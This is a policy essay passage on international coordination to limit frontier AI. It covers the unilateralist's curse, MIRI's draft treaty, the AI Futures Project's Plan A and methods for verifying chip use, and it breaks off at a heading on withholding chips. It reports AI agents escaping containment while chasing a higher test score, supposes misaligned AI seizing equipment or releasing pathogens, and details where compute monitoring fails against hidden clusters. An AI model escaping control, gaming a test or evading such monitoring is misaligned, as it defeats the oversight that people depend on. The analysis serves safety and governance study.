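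- **Type 0:** A technology has a hidden danger, and people would go ahead with it even if they were well coordinated, because they wrongly expect the benefits to exceed the costs.

A race between a few frontier developers is closest to Type 2a. To show how a small risk of accident can belong to this type, Bostrom imagines a variation on the Manhattan Project. Its leaders learn that an atomic explosion has a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that they need ten more years of study to find out whether it would. They would strongly prefer that everyone wait, but they might go ahead because they feared Nazi Germany would get the bomb first.

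An agreement between a few companies and governments could deal with a danger of this type. If dangerous AI became cheap enough for anyone to build or run, the danger would be Type 1, and a treaty between governments would help only if each of them could police its own population very closely. How many people can build such a system depends largely on how much computing power it takes. An agreement to slow down would help against a Type 0 danger only if it gave researchers time to discover the danger. Otherwise the parties, unaware of the danger, would agree to go ahead.

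### When developers mean well

A developer can be dangerous without being selfish or reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider N agents, any of whom can carry out an initiative alone. The initiative's value to the common good, V, is the same whoever carries it out. Each agent wants to act only if V is positive but has to estimate V, and the agents' errors are independent.

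If V is negative, the initiative goes ahead as soon as one agent overestimates it badly enough. The chance of this is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the chance that an agent's error is below x. Suppose that V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would go ahead by mistake 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It requires no bias in the individual estimates, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

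The agents can avoid most of the harm fairly easily by pooling their information or taking a vote. They can also allow for the curse without communicating. In an example from the paper, four agents do best if each acts only when its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. By the formula, this reduces the chance that someone carries out the harmful initiative from 50% to 9%. An initiative worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. Scientists have also managed to agree on restraint. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

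The model fits AI developers only loosely. A developer may think a new system would be safer in its own hands than in a rival's, so V depends on who acts. Developers also see many of the same test results, so their errors are not independent, which weakens the curse. And they have money at stake. But even developers who all wanted the best for humanity would, in the model, tend to release dangerous systems too often, so removing the profit motive would not remove the problem.

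A blog post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, views acting alone more favorably. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the others with access to them. But they note that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures. With AI, we also can't learn from history how often unilateral action ends in human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

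The curse can also prevent a good agreement. Suppose a treaty is worth +1 to the world and five states must all ratify it. If their errors follow the same distribution as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. A treaty that takes effect once enough important states have joined avoids this problem, though it needs another way to deal with states that stay out.

### Could careful developers protect everyone?

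Karnofsky compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which one mine could endanger all the runners. He divides developers and governments into cautious and incautious ones, and hopes the cautious ones together will always be strong enough to contain the rest. They could stop others from deploying misaligned systems, or keep those systems from causing a catastrophe. If cautious developers stopped building AI, the incautious ones would probably end up with stronger systems.

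Once cautious developers have AI they can trust, they can use it for defence. It could find and repair security holes, look for dangerous projects and help with safety research. Misaligned systems would also find it harder to make money and gain allies if they had to compete with equally capable safe ones.

Karnofsky did not think this would happen by itself. Companies have good commercial reasons to make AI safe enough to sell, but that may take much less work than ruling out a catastrophe. Several of his proposals are forms of coordination, including deals between companies, regulation and enforceable treaties. Governments might have to stop a dangerous project with sanctions, cyberattacks or military force. His plan therefore still requires careful developers to coordinate, even if careless ones never agree to it.

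In July 2025, Karnofsky told Robert Wiblin on a podcast that humanity was taking far more risk than it should, but that things had roughly even odds of going well if it stayed reckless. If he is right about the odds, one careless developer does not make disaster certain.

Christiano makes a more abstract argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, each should end up with about as much as the AI, so humans should keep about 99% in total. The assumption is that for any strategy open to the AI, humans have one that works at least as well for them, though it need not be the same strategy.

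If this is true, a careless developer with a small share of the world's computing power would lose control of only a small share of the future. But the argument holds only if humans have aligned AI as capable as the misaligned kind, and careful developers have not built such aligned AI yet. The argument also treats the future as a fixed quantity for the parties to divide. A misaligned system might be able to destroy much of what humans value, for example by releasing a pathogen, and might lose little itself. Humans could gain nothing by copying that strategy. They could win by striking first, but only if they knew the system was misaligned and where it was running.

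In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes changing the balance between attack and defence. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people better than they help attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, and "acc" for acceleration.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry devices that can detect the virus within a day or so of its identification. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive, which ends the pandemic within two months. Such a defence is a sum-of-efforts good that works even if 40% of people ignore it. If people can defend against a dangerous technology in this way, a single careless person is not enough to cause a catastrophe with it.

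Buterin found one objection especially compelling. There may not be enough time, because building such defences could take decades, while superintelligence might be only about six years away. He therefore considers other measures, starting with legal liability. He suggests, for example, making companies liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to improve their security. He also warns that armies are the most likely source of a catastrophe, and that governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

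If liability were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. So even a leading advocate of decentralised defence would want some global coordination as a fallback in case advanced AI arrives soon.

### How defence is doing in 2026

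Defenders have less time if dangerous capabilities spread quickly. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so defenders may have only that long after the release of a dangerous closed model before anyone can download one of similar ability. They have longer if the developer uses the model to strengthen defences before releasing it.

Developers can't take an open-weight model back after releasing it. They can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but users could undo this with extra training, a step Buterin describes as only a speed bump.

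Four months could be enough to repair the most important flaws in widely used software, but not everyone would install the repairs by then. If the owners of half the remaining vulnerable computers did so every two months, a quarter of the computers would still be open to attack after four. A criminal needs only a few of them to steal money, but may need many to shut down a whole country's power supply. Other defences take much longer. Fitting air filters in most of the world's buildings would take years, and Bostrom suggests there may be no protective technology at all against nuclear weapons.

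OpenAI's agents did little damage when they escaped in July 2026, which is mildly encouraging about containment. But they were only trying to get a higher test score, so the incident is weak evidence about how hard it would be to contain a system determined to stay free.

That escape, and the milder incidents at other companies, also make it harder to divide developers into careful and careless ones. If the careful developers' own systems escape, the calculation above may be wrong to put those developers at 1%, and their defensive AI may not be trustworthy when the world needs it. A thief could also steal one of their models and use it to attack the systems it was supposed to defend.

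This evidence makes it doubtful that one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe with today's systems. The damage so far has been small, and the strongest models belong to companies with some interest in defence. The evidence is much less reassuring about biological weapons, where defences are slow to build, and about a superintelligence, which might defeat all its opponents before they could respond.

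### When every system obeys its owner

Competition could do great harm even if every developer solved the alignment problem. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges describes how aligned AI systems might fail to reach a bargain and start a war that none of their owners wanted. The American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, though both would have regarded it as a catastrophe.

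Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states let their AI systems negotiate over territory worth 100. One fair-looking rule gives each state 50, and another gives 70 to state A, which has invested more there, and 30 to state B. The systems settle if they insist on the same rule, but otherwise the states fight and both get nothing. A prefers the 70–30 rule and B prefers equal shares. The game has an equilibrium in which each system chooses its rule at random, and war then breaks out 52% of the time. A gets 29 on average and B gets 19, so each does worse than it would by accepting the other's preferred rule.

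More intelligence would not necessarily help. There are many reasonable rules for dividing things, and a system that insists on its own idea of fairness is harder to exploit. If the systems try to agree on a rule, they have to bargain over it, and that bargaining can fail in the same way. They may also start from different beliefs, so one may make a serious threat that the other takes for a bluff.

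Torges thinks this is most likely between systems that different developers trained separately, and finds a parallel among humans. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The average offer among Western university students is usually 42 to 48%. In fifteen small-scale societies, the average ranged from 25 to 57%, so an offer that is normal in one place could be an insult in another.

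Avoiding such conflicts involves more parties than preventing misalignment does. Even careful developers have to coordinate, because aligning a system with its owner doesn't make it compatible with anyone else's. But this coordination is easier and resembles Barrett's common standards. Once developers have chosen compatible rules, none of them gains by switching to different rules, so they have little need for inspectors or penalties. Developers are also better placed than their future AI systems to choose the rules, because they don't yet know whom each rule will favour.

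Developers might still fail to coordinate. In a close race, each may hold out for the rule it thinks will suit it, or may settle its system's behaviour before it knows what its rivals have done. They may not notice the problem at all. Torges suggests letting different companies' systems play against each other before release, which would reveal many incompatibilities. Two developers could also build a joint system, though running it together would be much harder than agreeing on a standard.

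One reply is that advanced systems will work out a mutually acceptable rule by reasoning together. Torges accepts that they might, but sees no guarantee that training will produce systems that reason this way. Another reply is that if one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to the rules it has chosen. That is plausible, but it applies only to races with a clear leader. Governments could also let only humans decide whether to go to war. This would prevent a purely automatic war, but humans nearly started a war themselves in 1962.

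*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence gradually, without a war or a disobedient machine. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, governments and companies need people less, and people lose some of their power to object. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to fear a general strike.

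This is closest to Bostrom's Type 2b. A company that replaces its managers with AI gains an advantage and does only slight damage to human influence. If it doesn't, competitors that do may take its customers. The harm doesn't require a careless developer, and a careful one can't prevent it by making its own systems safe, because the systems are doing what their owners want.

Preventing this seems to require much wider coordination than preventing misalignment, because it depends on the choices of every employer and government as well as AI developers. But a country can act by itself to tax AI companies, spread their ownership among its citizens and require human officials to make certain decisions. It needs other countries to do the same only if these measures leave it too weak to compete with them. The process would also be slow enough for voters to notice and respond while they still had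 power.

People could also use AI to defend their own interests. If everyone had a loyal and capable AI adviser, they might keep their influence, as Christiano's argument suggests. But he assumes only that a good strategy exists, and people may not follow it. They might hand over control for convenience, or richer people might have the best advisers.

A few countries that took no precautions against a gradual loss of influence would not ruin things for all the others, whereas a single misaligned superintelligence might. So preventing this loss probably takes the cooperation of more people than preventing misalignment does, but it can succeed even if many more of them refuse.

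## Who would have to agree and how compliance could be checked

The number of parties an agreement needs depends on who could build a frontier system. Building one currently takes thousands of specialised chips. Only a few factories can make these chips, and most of the chips are in two countries. A handful of governments could therefore limit what everyone else can train, if they could agree and check on one another.

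### Where the chips are

The world's AI computing power in May 2026 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A year earlier, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. Parrack put the ratio at about nine to one in 2026, so the gap may have grown. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

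Training is even more concentrated. Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, found that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

Most frontier AI chips belong to known companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and they rent much of what they use from large technology companies. Governments could therefore police many developers through the companies that rent it to them.

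The supply of new chips depends on even fewer companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in them. TSMC prints the circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In China, Huawei and SMIC are building a separate supply chain.

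### The smallest group that could bind everyone

The United States and China could stop nearly all frontier training by stopping their own, but the halt would not last long unless other countries were stopped too. If other countries still have about 10% of the world's AI computing power, they have about 2 million H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft treaty, 100,000 of these working together could perform 10^24 operations, the treaty's limit for a training run, in about three hours. Other countries lack a developer close to the frontier, but Scher and colleagues expect that the nearest one would catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

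To prevent this, the two governments would need to control the supply of chips, which means bringing in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. These five could decide who gets new advanced chips, and the chips that other countries already own would be out of date within a few years. Of the five, only the United States and China would have to give up a race they are running. The other three rely heavily on the United States for their security, though Astral Codex Ten goes too far in describing the places with chip factories outside the United States and China as client states on very short leashes.

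Taiwan is a special case because China does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors in under a separate agreement.

As few as about five governments could set binding limits on frontier AI training, but the two most important ones trust each other least.

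### What would make the group larger

As researchers find better methods, training a system to a given level of capability takes fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose that training a dangerous system today takes at least 10,000 H100 chips. At that rate, 1,000 would be enough after about two years, 100 after four and 16 after six. A single discovery can also bring years' worth of this reduction at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven.

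Newcomers can also build on existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them and train them further. Newcomers can also approach the frontier by copying stronger models through distillation. Distillation can't take them far beyond the frontier, so it matters less if the frontier stops advancing.

New chip makers would widen the group too, but probably more slowly. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If much simpler chips became good enough, a secret factory would be feasible, but by then secret data centres would be even harder to find.

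An agreement is harder to police the later it starts. Astral Codex Ten argues that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no deal between parties that distrust each other will work, because any of them could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

### MIRI's treaty: stop

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would halt the growth of AI capabilities until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that governs the treaty. The council would act only when both agree, and either could veto the decisions of its technical staff.

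The ban would cover training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would hand over its code and data for examination and use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and give written approval before the run began. The technical staff could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

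Within 120 days, every member would have to move all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites and submit a register of them, which it would update every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners would keep their chips but would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving them. The threshold of 16 follows from the limits on training, since 16 H100s running at a realistic but optimistic speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

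Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could generally buy chips from one another, but sellers would normally refuse non-members. The council could also cap total production, so that no member could build up a large stock of chips and then leave the treaty.

The most unusual clauses restrict research. Members would ban or supervise work on more efficient training of general AI, training spread across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions, but without them the 16-chip limit would have to fall by a factor of three each year, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

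A member that found credible evidence of a forbidden project, even in a country outside the treaty, could respond with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort it could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb it. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

### Plan A: slow down together

The AI Futures Project's Plan A of July 2026 allows AI to keep improving, but much more slowly. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Plan A co-author Thomas Larsen as wanting development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

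In the plan, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which each side's auditors can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training models there under a capability limit, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use these systems to work on alignment.

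Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo, the project's leader, explains the plan's four principles. The first is to buy time. The next two are that companies should publish nearly everything about how they train their models, and that other companies and countries should be able to catch up. The last is that the parties should be able to undo their progress, because computing power would keep growing during the slowdown and would make a new race much faster than the old one if the deal collapsed.

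*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the same interview, explains how the United States and China could undo it. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both would build them in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

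The two plans make different demands:

| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Stop advancing, give up its lead and admit Chinese inspectors | Slow down, publish its research, let China catch up and admit Chinese auditors |
| **China** | Stop advancing and admit American inspectors | Accept the same limits as the United States and admit American auditors |
| **Everyone else** | Join and declare large clusters, or lose access to chips and risk sanctions or force | Follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth |

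The sharpest disagreement is over whether to publish research. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that publishing new methods would speed up the search for an algorithm that needs little computing power, and wanted to make spreading such knowledge a crime. Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits, but worried that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether companies' systems were safe. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy wouldn't stop the two governments. If each had officials in the other's laboratories, both would learn of a very efficient algorithm and could use it in secret.

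Under Plan A, secret projects could read the published research but couldn't get the chips, so the open projects' larger computers are supposed to keep them ahead. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team acknowledges an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder" because developers could quickly turn all of it to building superintelligence if the rules broke down. MIRI's cap on chip production avoids this danger, and so would a version of Plan A that let research continue but restricted computing power.

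### Finding the chips

Under either plan, inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist, track new ones, and check what the declared ones are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten, who treat these as separate problems, compared eight proposals and found that most of the detail concerns checking declared chips. Finding hidden chips gets less attention and is the hardest of the three.

Governments would start with declarations, sales records and building permits. Satellites can then look for the cooling equipment that large data centres need, and electricity companies can look for customers who draw a lot of power day and night. All these methods work worse on smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size with the time it would take to break MIRI's training limit, calculated from Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed:

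| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 MW | A cooling plant far too large for the building | 28 hours |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000-chip limit comes from this one public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that tried to hide a site might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

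MIRI's treaty allows 16 chips outside declared sites, but satellites can reliably find only sites with about 10,000 or more. A site between those sizes could break the training limit within days. That would not by itself be a catastrophe, since training DeepSeek-R1 took four times as many operations as the limit allows and didn't cause one. The danger is a larger project that runs for longer. In a year, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, nearly 80 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took.

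New chips are much easier to track. Inspectors can record each one at the factory and check that it arrives at a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this tracking enough for now, and if it failed, governments could shut down the few factories that make the chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The simplest way to make sure a chip isn't training a dangerous AI is to switch it off and have someone watch it. MIRI's treaty would require this whenever inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing. Every other method is meant to let people keep using chips for permitted purposes.

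Most of those purposes are inference, which means running a model that already exists. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Inspectors could therefore replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones, so that the chips could still run existing models for customers but not train a large one. They could also measure power use and network traffic, and watch the machines with tamper-proof cameras.

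A more precise method uses network taps, devices that copy the signals passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The check would work like this:

1. The tap turns all the traffic into hashes, which are short codes that act as fingerprints. The inspectors receive only the hashes.
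2. The operator of the data centre stores the traffic itself.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the records at random, and the operator must produce them. If anyone has changed a record, its hash no longer matches.
4. A computer in a sealed room repeats the work. If the operator was running an approved model, it gives the same output.

Random checks can catch rare violations. If 1% of the records come from forbidden work, 300 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, about 3,000 checks are needed for the same chance. But taps on the cables record only the data that crosses them, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes checks on the chips' memory as a possible addition.

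Engineers could instead build the monitoring into the chips. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post from August 2026, argues that rivals are unlikely to agree on a chip that both trust, because each would fear that the other's spies had tampered with the design. They can more easily agree to physical inspections. Network taps avoid the problem because each side can check the results on its own chips.

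### Watching the people

A project that uses few chips still needs people who know how to build AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Monitoring gets harder if it has to cover everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, probably millions of people.

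Informers may be the best defence against a secret site hidden from above. The treaty would protect people who report violations, along with their families, and offer them asylum. Someone working on a secret project may well fear superintelligence too, and money can't easily outweigh that reason to report it. It is hard to predict how many would take the risk in a country that punishes dissent severely.

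If intelligence or an informer identified a suspicious site, the council could order an inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. As drafted, this requires the consent of both council members, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country could still use its own intelligence services to investigate further. But enforcement between these two countries, the members that matter most, would depend on what each could find out for itself and was willing to do about it.

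### What is ready

Some of these methods already exist, while others are still designs:

| Method | State | Expected development time |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images, sales records, interviews** | Available now | None |
| **Inspectors, cameras, switching chips off** | In use at nuclear or other industrial sites | None |
| **Network taps and repeated calculations** | In development | 1 to 2 years |
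| **Monitoring built into chips** | In development | Months for a weak version, 2 to 5 years for one that could resist a state |

The estimate of one to two years for network taps comes from Astral Codex Ten. The estimates for chips come from a 2024 study cited by Scher and colleagues, who found little progress a year later and so still expected two to five more years. Scher and Thiergart (2025) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of methods they examined needed years of research and development before they could be used.

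The more optimistic estimate will hold only if someone does the engineering work. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, the hardware firm Amodo Design reviewed the 17 engineering tasks that Plan A's method needs. It rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. Money shouldn't be the obstacle, since Kokotajlo's team expects the initial equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre to test the technology.

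Governments could still begin a halt without waiting years for better tools. They could start by using inspectors and keeping chips idle, then allow more uses as the tools arrived. Plan A depends more on the new tools, because it lets developers keep training powerful models and lets the models do research. Scher and colleagues point out that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. Stopping is therefore easier to verify than slowing down, though the parties would have to give up more.

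### Could a secret project win?

*Plan A* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* noted that the median came to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the author replied that this did not yet account for the chance of detection. The percentage sounds small because *Plan A* expects the world to have far more chips by then. The hidden computing power would equal about 7% of the world's total in May 2026.

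Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of hidden chips is what matters, because a cluster large enough to build superintelligence is dangerous however many other chips exist. The AI Futures Project replies that a secret project could not keep up with the open ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. The same reader asked what would prevent a secret team from discovering the methods that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. Nothing would prevent it entirely, so the estimate rests on a guess about how productive such a team would be. MIRI's treaty has the same weakness, and a secret project could overtake the other projects more easily if they had stopped.

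### Secrets, surveillance and force

A government that lets its rival's experts into its data centres risks having them steal the models and customers' data stored there, and military sites are even more sensitive. The technical safeguards against theft are fairly good. Inspectors would see hashes instead of data, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* suggests letting the operator monitor everything that leaves the tap. MIRI's treaty would also rely more on automatic checks at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less access there. That would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but it would also make violations at those sites easier to hide.

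A worse danger is that governments could use the system against their own people. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of Plan A points out that the plan would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI, when businesses and politicians depend on AI for nearly everything. Computers with up to 100 billion H100-equivalents of power could serve customers with no guarantee that their conversations would be deleted, while the full guarantee would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents.

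One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work fairly well with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under most other plans, which leave powerful AI with fewer companies and give the public less insight into how they train it. Scher and colleagues defend their treaty in a similar way, arguing that without it perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. These are good arguments for preferring either plan to an uncontrolled race. But as another reader of the critique observed, neither is a reason to expect governments to keep the privacy rules once they have the equipment to break them.

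Both plans also give the strongest states a lot of power over everyone else. Under MIRI's treaty, the council reviews any use of force afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block any ruling against itself. Under Plan A, either country could cripple the other's economy by destroying its new data centres. The critic considers this less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts disagree about whether a rival's AI research has become dangerous. The plan has no formal procedure for settling such disputes, and in the scenario the two presidents argue until one gives way.

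The author replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and that the team would welcome a better one. But the critic's main point was that governments might refuse to sign a deal that exposed them to such a threat with so few rules. Governments are uncertain about the danger from AI, but they can easily see the danger from a rival with a kill switch.

### Would both sides want the same deal?

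Even with perfect verification, the United States and China would still have to bargain over who gains. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China with the concessions the United States is least likely to make, such as access to American research and time to catch up. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as an attempt to keep it behind permanently.

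China may not think it needs a deal. The critic of Plan A notes that China leads the United States in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive. The plan's author granted that this would weaken China's reasons for signing, but replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to sign. Both points are right, but the two countries have to want a deal at the same time, which is most likely if both fear losing control of AI more than they fear falling behind. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20% chance that it or something like it will happen.

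## Attempts to do without agreement: staying ahead, export controls and deterrence

A deal like Plan A is so unlikely that a way to avoid catastrophe without one would be very valuable. The main proposals are to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, to keep advanced chips out of China, and to threaten any project that gets too close to superintelligence. None of them requires China's agreement, but most depend on China reacting in a particular way.

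### Staying ahead

Aschenbrenner set out the best-known early version in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of AI development by about 2027 or 2028, and he wanted it to lead an alliance of democracies to superintelligence by a comfortable margin. A lead of years, rather than months, would allow time to stop and fix an alignment problem. Once victory was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted rules on safety and the spread of the technology. The plan therefore included an agreement with China, but only once China would have little choice. As of December 2026, private companies still run the leading American projects, and they are only about six months ahead.

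Dario Amodei's version relies more on making countries want to join. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and withhold them from adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and reject AI-powered repression. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, so membership would be very valuable. The coalition would start with democracies, admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally grow to include everyone. If some governments never joined, its members would at least be well placed to contain them.

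According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei has since written, in a September essay, that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. In November he restated the international part of his plan as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". So in its latest form, staying ahead is partly a way to manage until there is an agreement with China, and it works only while the lead lasts.

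In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) objects that the risks Amodei describes, such as an AI-designed biological weapon or an AI that escaped control, would threaten countries inside and outside the coalition alike. He argues that managing such risks requires verification in the places where they arise, and rules that the countries expected to obey them have helped to write. A closed group can't easily provide either. He points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors dealt with rivals as well as friends, and he wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI before the next big leap in capability.

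The point about verification is strong for China and weaker for most other countries, which have few chips and no developer near the frontier. As for legitimacy, the Non-Proliferation Treaty won broad membership even though it let five states keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to all other members. Ryan also mentions that in 2001, after a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. He sensibly takes this as a reason to start early, but it also counts against him, because it shows that an early start may not be enough.

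### What a lead looks like from behind

A lead provides time for safety work only if the country that is behind lets the leader keep it. Katzke and Futerman warned that a state might attack first if its rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Such a state would fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", in which the winner uses its advantage to threaten the state's survival. The state might risk nuclear war to prevent this.

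Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that the United States will gain such an advantage and a 40% chance that it would then use that advantage to ruin them. They therefore see a 20% chance of ruin. If attacking the American project would remove that danger, an attack makes sense to them as long as they expect its consequences to be less than a fifth as bad as ruin. A larger American lead raises the first probability. Only a credible assurance from Washington can lower the second, and it has to convince the people who trust Washington least.

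Bauschard likewise says that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also expects a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. International relations scholars call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself and another sees this as aggression and arms in turn. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for never discussing this dilemma.

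Staying ahead by six months gives China little reason to panic, but six months is too short if making AI safe takes years. A lead of several years would give enough time but would frighten China much more.

Bauschard also doubts that a lead in models would matter as much as Amodei thinks. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China used AI in more factories and vehicles. A drone also needs minerals, factories and engineers as well as software. If he is right, China has less to fear from American models and the United States has less to lose by slowing down. But he overstates his case when he says Amodei assumes that AI will stay obedient whenever the subject is China. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks before adding that they could dominate democracies if they avoided those risks.

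### Withholding chips

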